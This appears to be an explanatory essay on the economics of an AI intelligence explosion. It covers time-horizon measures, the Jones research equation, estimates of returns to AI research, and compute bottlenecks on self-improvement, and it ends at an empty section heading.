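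Hours are a familiar unit with a true zero, but one doubling of the time horizon may not represent as much improvement as another. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task was for AI from which models solved it, and compared this with how long people took. Among tasks that took people between about two and thirty minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also calculated each model's ability without converting it into time, and after rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons. METR's graph may therefore be a good measure of capability on a scale like Epoch's, even where its hours are misleading.

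The hours also depend on who does the work. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio were the same for every task, it would change all the horizons but not their doubling time.

An intelligence explosion would soon exceed the range this measure can cover. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR could place its horizon only between 5 and 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Nguyen and Fithian note that the graph ended in May 2026.

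### A harmless infinity

Even if METR had all the long tasks it wanted and some model's horizon went to infinity, this would be less dramatic than it sounds. Ord shows why with a related measure, the average time between failures. A system that does hour-long jobs and gets 10% of them wrong fails once in ten hours of work on average. If its error rate falls by one percentage point a month, the average time between failures is 20 hours after five months, 100 hours after nine, and infinite after ten. That growth is singular, but the share of jobs done correctly rises only from 90% to 100% over the same ten months.

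Ord compares this with the edge of a black hole, where an early mathematical description contained an infinity. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from the coordinates and not from anything that happens there.

An infinite time horizon would mean that a system could do the kinds of tasks in METR's collection at any length without mistakes. It might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute. Kwa and colleagues say that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. The two measures in Ord's example aren't similar in his sense, because one can grow forever and the other can't. How worrying it is to forecast that some measure will go to infinity depends on what the system could do on that date.

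### Whether intelligence keeps up with hardware

Thorstad accepts that computers have improved exponentially, but argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly. He cites a 2022 study by Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each case, people applied exponentially more computing power over time, but performance improved only linearly.

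Thorstad also points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible. If intelligence grows less than proportionately, it can grow exponentially only if the underlying technology improves faster than exponentially. He invites anyone who dislikes his measures to name a plausible one that has grown exponentially, and says nobody has done so.

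The evidence from chess and Go is weaker than it looks, because it is measured in Elo points. Ord doesn't discuss Thorstad, but Ord's example applies directly, since linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in the odds of winning. But that alone doesn't show that intelligence keeps up with hardware. Doubling the odds takes about 120 Elo points. If each doubling of computing power added only 60, the odds would double with every fourfold increase, so they would grow exponentially but still fall further behind the hardware.

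METR's time horizon, which appeared after Thorstad's paper, is the sort of measure he asked for. It grew exponentially for six years, on tasks that people are paid to do. But its logarithm is at least as good a measure of capability, so a sceptic can use that instead and describe the same progress as linear.

The best reply is that the loop only requires better AI to speed up AI research, even if intelligence grows more slowly than transistor counts. Neither scale shows how much a given improvement would help research. A few points' difference in ability might determine whether a system can run a research project by itself, and a much larger difference might then add little. Thorstad's argument still works against anyone who infers directly from hardware growth that machines will become a thousand times as intelligent as people. They need to explain what "a thousand times" means and why such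 a machine would be proportionately better at designing others.

### Counting workers instead

Chollet would object to all the measures so far, because they record what a system can do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued, as Ord summarises it, that intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. On this view, a company that raises its model's scores by giving it far more practice has made it more skilled but not more intelligent. An explosion would mean that models needed less and less practice to master unfamiliar tasks, and the Epoch index could rise steeply without that happening. Chollet proposed a test made up of abstract puzzles, called ARC, but the share of puzzles a system solves is also a benchmark score.

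Algorithmic efficiency avoids some of these difficulties. To say that it has doubled, researchers only need to recognise that two models are equally capable and that one required half as much compute. They don't have to know how far apart two different levels of capability are, and compute has a true zero, so ratios of compute are meaningful.

But suitable pairs of models are scarce, so Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress less directly. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained the same way at several sizes, to estimate how much extra compute improves capability. They then attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but estimates from the three families ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold one. The method also assumes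 that better algorithms help equally at every scale of compute, which they had too little data to check.

Despite this uncertainty, many recent models of the explosion track efficiency, because it converts easily into workers. Ord's example is a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which AI can already do research as well as a person. AI labour is then the available compute multiplied by efficiency. If a company's chips can run a million AI researchers and efficiency doubles, the same chips can run two million. The model only has to assume that the researchers are good enough to do the work, without specifying how intelligent they are.

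In this kind of explosion, efficiency would rise steeply on a fixed stock of chips, but the researchers would not necessarily become any cleverer. Ord therefore says such a model describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. Even with unlimited efficiency, AI might remain worse than people at tasks where no program can check the quality of the work, because current training methods depend so much on checkable answers.

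He regards the labour model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more productive. The bound holds only if nothing outside the model, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, slows the researchers down.

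## The feedback loop as an equation

Davidson's labour model starts from an equation about ordinary economic growth, as do most recent attempts to calculate whether the loop would compound or fade. The economist Charles Jones devised the equation because earlier theories wrongly implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Rich countries had been hiring more and more researchers without growing any faster. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones changed the theory so that an economy needs a growing number of researchers just to keep growing at the same rate.

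### Crowded researchers and scarce ideas

Jones's equation is

dA/dt = k · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A stands for the level of technology in Jones's work and for algorithmic efficiency in the debate about AI. The left side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising at a given moment. L is the number of researchers, and k is a constant that reflects how productive they are.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding among researchers. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, some of them duplicate one another's work or lose time coordinating, so λ is normally lower. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast, and ten times as many only about 4 times as fast.

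The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = k · L^λ / A^β

If β were 0, a fixed staff could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year forever. If β is 0.5, that percentage halves by the time efficiency has quadrupled. Whenever β is above 0, a fixed staff keeps making progress but can't sustain exponential growth, because each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

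A growing staff can make up for this. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at about λ/β times that rate. This ratio, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, so a staff that grows by 10% a year eventually raises efficiency by about 12% a year. Jones concluded that long-run economic growth depends on population growth, which supplies new researchers.

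### When AI supplies the researchers

A better technology gives an economy more researchers only slowly, by helping it to support more people. In AI research the link could be immediate. Once AI can do research as well as a person, Davidson's model puts the size of the research staff at

L = C · A

where C is the compute that a company devotes to running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with research fully automated, even today's pace of efficiency gains would expand the staff a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

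Putting C · A in place of L gives

dA/dt = k · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

In a software intelligence explosion, C stays fixed, so only A changes on the right side of the equation. If the exponent 1+λ−β is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and Ord shows that growth in this equation is then singular. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. The exponent is above 1 when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r is above 1.

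At the threshold, doubling efficiency gives a company just enough extra researchers to double it again in the same time. It needs more researchers each time because the remaining ideas are harder to find. If r is 1.2, it needs 78% more researchers and gets 100% more, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is 0.8, it needs 138% more and still gets only 100%, so the next doubling takes longer.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a more general version of this condition by adding elasticities. In the simple model, a 1% rise in efficiency changes the speed of progress, dA/dt, by 1−β per cent directly and by another λ per cent through the larger staff. Progress speeds up without outside help if the two sum to more than 1. A company could therefore automate all its AI research and still see progress fade. They point out that Good's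 explosion thus doesn't follow "unquestionably" from a machine that can design better machines.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, instead of the usual λ/β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, his r would be 1.1 and the usual r would be 1.2. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but an estimate of one can't be used as an estimate of the other.

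The weakest step in the derivation is L = C · A, because it treats researchers as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this view, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Higher efficiency is like adding more automated researchers, while higher capability lets them do new kinds of work.

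The objection matters most before AI has fully automated research. If a company's AI can't choose good research questions, running twice as many copies won't make it much better at choosing them. The simple equation is more reasonable if every copy is as good as the company's best people.

### Ten doublings

In the AI version of the equation, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three invented cases, all with λ = 0.6. Times are in multiples of the first doubling time.

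| β | r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 | 2.55 | 16.7 |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. For comparison, one measure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or nearly ten halvings.

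The top row shows singular growth, where the model reaches infinity after about fifteen times the first doubling time. But early growth looks much the same whether r is above or below 1. If the first doubling takes a month, three doublings take 2.8 months with r at 1.2, 3 months with r at 1, and 3.3 months with r at 0.8. By then efficiency has risen eightfold, and one delayed experiment could still hide whether the loop is heading for an explosion or fading.

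Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, studied how soon an observer could tell that progress was accelerating. In their version of the model, improvements arrive at random times, a little faster on average as efficiency rises. The randomness leaves the threshold at r = 1 but makes the date of the explosion uncertain. They also derive how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. For the top row of the table, if each improvement raises efficiency by 1% and the observer accepts a 5% risk of error either way, their formula gives about 320 improvements, by which point efficiency would have risen about 24-fold. This assumes that the observer sees every improvement and knows both the starting rate and how much faster improvements would arrive if progress were accelerating, whereas outsiders see only published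 papers and new models.

A fading loop can still make progress much faster than people managed alone, and for a long time. Suppose that a company's human researchers double efficiency every twelve months, and that AI then takes over and first doubles it in one month. With λ = 0.6, the equation gives that speed-up if AI makes the effective staff about sixty times larger. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, but efficiency still doubles eight times in the first year, which would have taken people eight years at their old pace. After twenty doublings, the next still takes only eight months.

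A loop above the threshold can also be slow. If r is 1.2 but the first doubling takes two years, the first ten take fifteen years. Judging how disruptive the next few years might be therefore requires knowing how fast the loop starts, as well as whether r is above 1. How strongly growth accelerates also depends on the gap between λ and β, which r alone doesn't determine. With λ = 0.96 and β = 0.8, r is again 1.2, but with the same two-year first doubling, the first ten take only about 13 years.

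All these figures assume that λ and β stay constant while efficiency rises a thousandfold. Cunningham and colleagues think they may not, and describe a possible growth spurt, in which progress accelerates by itself for a while and then stops accelerating. World population shows how such an extrapolation can fail. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted two thousand years of population figures with a curve that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth slowed decades before that date.

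### Reinvestment and recalcitrance

The idea of a threshold is older than the use of Jones's equation in this debate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that the central question is the size of what he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more intelligent an AI becomes each time it uses its intelligence to get faster hardware or better algorithms.

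He illustrated this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi started under the University of Chicago's sports ground in December 1942. The reaction's growth depended on how many new neutrons each neutron led to on average. While that figure was below 1, the reaction rose a little each time Fermi pulled out a control rod, then levelled off. At 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reaction down. Growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If all of them had come out at once, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same figure of 1.0006.

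Yudkowsky describes three outcomes for AI. In a "fizzle", each reinvestment yields much less than the last. In a "combustion", returns are just high enough to sustain growth, as in the world economy. In an "explosion", returns are well above that level and arrive quickly, because the AI can rewrite its software without waiting for new factories.

In the Jones model, r is the closest equivalent to Yudkowsky's multiplication figure, but the two thresholds mean different things. A nuclear reaction just above its threshold grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. An AI loop grows that way when r is exactly 1, and its doubling times shrink once r exceeds 1. If Yudkowsky's "combustion" means steady exponential growth, it therefore requires r to be exactly 1, a much more delicate condition than the comparison with the world economy suggests.

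The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the other well-known formulation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design work that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that work needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Intelligence rises faster when optimization power is larger or recalcitrance is smaller. The equation has the same form as Jones's if efficiency stands in for intelligence. Optimization power is then L^λ, the research staff adjusted for crowding, and recalcitrance is proportional to A^(β−1).

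Bostrom's two main examples are special cases of this. In both, an AI that becomes twice as intelligent does twice as much design work, so λ is 1. In the first, recalcitrance is constant, so β and r are also 1 and intelligence grows exponentially. In the second, recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, so β is 0 and ideas don't get harder to find. The AI's intelligence doubles every 18 months until it contributes as much as everyone else together. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and in the model intelligence becomes infinite 18 months after the AI reaches that point.

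Yudkowsky gives an example with the same assumptions. If human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and the engineers then become programs running on those computers, the next doublings take 18 months, 9, 4.5 and so on, for a total of 36 months. He doubts the figures and offers the example only to show that such engineers should work faster than human ones. The Jones model allows more cautious versions of both examples, because β can take any value between the extremes.

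### The researchers behind Moore's law

Bostrom justified his second example with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He reasoned that if capacity kept doubling while the amount of design work stayed roughly constant, recalcitrance must have been falling. Thorstad replies that the amount of design work was far from constant. He cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

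Thorstad thinks this is typical. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. He says AI researchers may cope better than people with the amount there is to know, but the shortage of easy ideas comes from the problem itself and would affect any researcher. Even a small decline in productivity would become large after many rounds of self-improvement.

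Thorstad is right about Bostrom's premise. Research effort grew while Moore's law held, so the record can't show that β is 0. But β above 0 isn't enough to stop an explosion, and the same figures suggest that β was quite small for chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the period he discusses, density doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. In the Jones model, steady growth at those rates means that r was about 5.

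An 18-fold increase in the number of chip designers was enough to keep Moore's law going. If the designers had been programs running on the chips, 21 doublings would have increased their number about two million times. Yudkowsky's paper contains a short version of this argument, credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, who observed that Intel does not employ 343 million people. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but much more slowly than the power of its chips.

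Thorstad's point about many rounds has a similar answer, because the workforce compounds too. In the example with r at 1.2, ten doublings of efficiency make each further percentage gain about 32 times as hard. They also make the staff about a thousand times larger, though crowding means it works only 64 times as fast, so growth is twice as fast as at the start. If r is 0.8, the gains become about 180 times as hard while the staff still works 64 times as fast, so growth slows, as Thorstad expects.

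Thorstad also concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, but whether it has depends on the scale used to measure progress. The research needed for each doubling of density rose 18-fold. But the last of the 21 doublings added about a million times as many transistors as the first, so each added transistor took far less research. If intelligence rises by a fixed amount with every doubling of hardware, as Elo points in chess roughly do, then each unit of intelligence has become harder to gain, as he says. But each added AI researcher has taken less research to gain if progress is measured by how many the hardware can run. The Jones model uses this second scale, so it avoids his objection, but it doesn't show whether the researchers become more intelligent.

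The calculation for chips is only a rough guide to AI. It attributes all of the progress to researchers, although chipmakers also spent vast sums on factories and equipment, and programs designing chips would still have had to wait for those factories. Other fields may also have a different r. The figures for crops suggest a far lower one, since yields grew more slowly even as research spending rose. Researchers have to measure whether AI algorithms are more like chips or crops.

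## Estimates of the returns to AI research

Researchers usually estimate r for software in the same way as for chips, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They can also divide the doubling time of research effort by the doubling time of efficiency. If efficiency doubles every 9 months and research effort every 13, r is 13 divided by 9, or about 1.4. Researchers can make this estimate before AI research is automated, as long as AI researchers will face the same diminishing returns as human ones.

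The division misleads when growth isn't steady. A fixed staff still makes some progress, so a field that hired nobody would seem to have infinite returns. If a field improves quickly at first, the method counts progress the original staff would have made anyway as a result of hiring new staff.

### Chess, vision and three other fields

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for five kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record how much each update raises its Elo rating. They converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted the full equation to 255 measurements,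 they got 0.83.

For the other four fields, the researchers had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. They started from a deliberately vague assumption about r, with a 90% range of about 0.03 to 37, and calculated how much the average rate of progress narrowed that range.

| Field | Growth in efficiency | r by simple division | Fitted r, with 90% range |
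|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 55% a year | 2.4 | 0.83 (about 0.6–1.1) |
| Computer vision | doubles in 9 months | 1.45 | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | doubles in 11 months | 1.66 | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | doubles in 2 years | 4.17 | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming | doubles in 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

The range for chess is a rough conversion of the paper's standard error of 0.15. SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, are the only case where the whole range lies above 1. But that estimate has the weakest basis, because its two-year doubling time combines the usual doubling time for hardware with a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

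"Efficiency" also means different things in different fields. The loop depends on how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run, but the vision figure measures the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a system needs. The chess figure is closer to what matters for the loop, since it measures how well a finished program plays in a given amount of computing time. But its measure of effort is the number of tests run, which is more like a measure of experiments than of thinking.

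Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, gives the most weight to chess because it has the best data. It considers the chess data weak evidence against an explosion, but still finds an r above 1 very plausible for software in general.

Erdil and colleagues also re-estimated r for the whole American economy and got about 0.25, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues had found. But they couldn't show statistically that the number of researchers had affected productivity. Research effort and productivity had risen together so smoothly that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. Estimates for AI have a similar problem, because staff, chips and efficiency have all grown quickly at the same time.

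### Why Eth and Davidson put r above 1

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use these estimates but weigh them differently, relying most on computer vision, where r was about 1.4, because it uses the same deep learning methods as today's leading models. SAT solvers and linear programming don't use those methods, and Stockfish mostly didn't. Eth and Davidson add that preliminary, unpublished work at Epoch suggested that r is at least as high for language models.

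They also make a rough estimate for algorithms of every kind. On large problems, the typical family of algorithms improved by 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of 4, though they warn readers not to rely on it.

Eth and Davidson then argue that such figures are too low for modern AI, for two reasons:

- The figures leave out post-training, the work of refining a model after its main training run and building tools around it. Anthropic once estimated informally that post-training was worth a threefold increase in compute every year, about as much as better training algorithms. Counting both might double r.
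- Measures of efficiency record the same task done more cheaply, and largely miss new abilities. Eth and Davidson think that counting these might plausibly double r again.

With these adjustments, they guess that r is between 1 and 4. They think improvement would compound because software seems to improve faster than the research effort behind it grows.

Both adjustments are generous. If companies hired many more people to do post-training, research effort grew along with the results, so r would rise by less than a factor of two. The allowance for new abilities is a judgement unsupported by measurement. Eth and Davidson point out that developers can use a gain in training efficiency to make a model more capable, so counting both in full would count some progress twice.

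Their range of 1 to 4 also describes research done while computing power was growing fast. For a fixed stock of chips, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2, which is half to twice the threshold and so hardly favours either side. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI has automated all AI research and people don't prevent the explosion. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a slightly higher estimate, a probability of about 60% that progress would keep accelerating, at least for a while, after the initial speed-up from automation.

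### Fifteen per cent per index point

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI that only helps with research is already enough to make progress accelerate by itself. Doubling the efficiency of such AI doesn't double the research effort, so they need to know how much it does add. Their condition multiplies three responses:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency > 1

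In this estimate, r again stands for the returns to research. The estimate assumes that efficiency triples every year. Research effort here combines staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so the estimate assumes that research effort also triples every year. Because efficiency and effort grow at the same rate, r is 1.

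They use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how capability responds to efficiency. Across existing models, the index rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, and they assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect.

They found almost no usable data on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculated how large the response would have to be for the product to exceed 1. With the other two values at 1 and 6.5, it must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

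When efficiency doubles, the index rises by 4.5 points. At 15% per point, this roughly doubles research effort, which is just enough to sustain the loop when r is 1.

The actual response seems to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between the two releases, Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% a point (1.09^16 is roughly 4). At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by less than half, and the loop has a little over half the required strength.

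Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high. They consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and when researchers finish their own tasks faster, research as a whole speeds up by less, because it also needs experiments. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the uplift doesn't quite correspond to the 16 points.

But 9% is an average, and they think the response is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither of those early models was of much use to them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for its own coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests its researchers found the newer models much more useful.

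The average response can be below the threshold even if the most recent response is above it. If the first 8 of the 16 points had added nothing and the last 8 had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last 8 would have raised productivity by about 19%. Nobody has published data that could distinguish this case from a steady 9% per point.

### How fast algorithms improve

The tripling of efficiency comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% range was five to fourteen months, or a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold improvement a year.

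Anson Ho, the lead author, has since moved to a much higher estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), his best guess is tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. He calls the evidence shoddy and says his guess might change from day to day.

Some of the disagreement comes from scarce data. One method is to compare the training compute of models with similar ability released at different times. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year. Comparing models released further apart gives a more plausible estimate. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold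 improvement a year.

Statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. In one of his own papers, Ho assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

The choice of rate can reverse the conclusion about the loop. In the table, the response of capability stays at 6.5 while the two growth rates that determine r vary.

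| Efficiency grows each year | Research effort grows each year | r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 1.6 | 10% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 23% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year and effort only threefold, the reported response of 9% a point is enough for progress to accelerate by itself. If the true uplift was twofold instead of fourfold, the response was about 4% a point, and progress would not accelerate by itself in any row of the table. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues is therefore more useful for showing which measurements matter than for its answer.

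### Whose effort, and whose ideas

Research effort is almost as hard to measure as efficiency. The available figures for AI companies count all employees, including those who sell the product or run the offices. If the number of researchers has grown more slowly than the total, the true r is higher than the estimate. Spending is also an imperfect measure, because a company that doubles its research budget may partly be bidding up salaries, and its later hires may be less able than its earlier ones. For academic fields, Erdil and colleagues warn that the estimate depends on how the field is defined. A narrow count of authors in a new specialty can grow very fast because it starts near zero, which lowers the estimate of r.

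Other mistakes make r look too high. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone did this, because the two models don't look different enough, and he thinks much of the gain came from better training data. Outside companies supply some of that data, and one of them, Surge AI, had over a billion dollars in revenue. The AI companies' headcounts don't include these suppliers' staff, so an estimate of r may count the results of their work but not the effort.

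Efficiency estimates can also miss the compute used to produce training data. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency if researchers leave out the compute used to train BERT.

Most estimates of algorithmic progress credit researchers with whatever improvement the growth in compute doesn't explain, which is right only if better algorithms help equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gain it measured came from a few changes that help much more at large scale. Part of the progress credited to researchers may therefore have come from buying more chips, and a self-improvement loop with a fixed stock of chips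 might not see the same gains.

One of Ho's corrections, for faster progress, raises r, roughly doubling it if efficiency grows tenfold instead of threefold. The other, for the contribution of growing compute, lowers r by an unknown amount. On balance, Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before investigating, but he doesn't rule it out.

### Whether past returns will last

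Even a perfect estimate of r would describe only past research. In the vision data, people doubled efficiency about thirteen times in ten years. An explosion would need r to stay above 1 for many more doublings, with AI doing the work. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. They see no reason for that limit to lie just above the first AI systems that can automate the research. If they are right, the sooner automation arrives, the more likely r is to be above 1 at that point, because researchers will have used up fewer of the easier improvements.

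Dividing growth rates is also exact only while progress is steady. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect it to stay steady if AI begins to speed up its own development, so the method is least reliable when people would most want to use it. In chess, where growth wasn't steady, simple division overstated r nearly threefold. If Cunningham and colleagues' own estimate of 1 is too high by the same factor, the true r is about a third.

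More observations of the same kind may not help much. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and the models are too weak to settle the question, and that targeted experiments are the best way forward. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. To save money, the company could use AI researchers instead of human ones. It could also ask its managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

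## Limits set by computing power, experiments and data

A software intelligence explosion adds researchers but no chips. AI research is largely experimental, and with a fixed stock of chips, each researcher has less computing power as the number of researchers grows. If doubling the number of researchers without doubling the computing power produced almost no extra progress, the feedback loop would be hard to sustain.

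### One slow part

Suppose a project takes a human team eight weeks of thinking and coding and two weeks of waiting for experiments. AI can speed up the thinking and coding but not the experiments.

| Speed-up of thinking and coding | Length of the project | Speed-up of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 weeks | 1.7-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.8 weeks | 3.6-fold |
| 100-fold | 2.08 weeks | 4.8-fold |
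| unlimited | 2 weeks | 5-fold |

The experiments take a fifth of the original time, so the project can never go more than five times as fast. If they took half the time, the limit would be twice as fast, and if they took 1%, it would be 100 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

The calculation assumes that the team keeps running the same experiments. With a hundred times as much thinking, it might find one experiment that answers the question as well as the original five, and the two weeks would shrink too. The limit therefore depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

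### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, like bakers and ovens. They call them substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will raise its compute per researcher by s%. Inputs are complements if s is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

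The usual formula, with equal weight on the two inputs, is

research output = (½·E^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/s

E is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, and both start at 1. When s is 1, the formula becomes √(E × L). The table shows the factor by which research output rises if labour grows while experimental compute stays fixed.

| s | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
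|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that the threshold in the Jones model does not change if s is above 1, and that if s is exactly 1, the fixed compute lowers the returns to research without capping progress. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill guess from company budgets that compute has a weight of about two thirds, which divides r by three and puts all their estimates of r below the threshold.

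If s is below 1, explosive growth requires ideas to get easier to find as efficiency rises. If they did, a fixed staff of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. But this condition concerns the long run. If s is just below 1, the ceiling is so high that progress could become very fast before reaching it.

### Estimates from four companies

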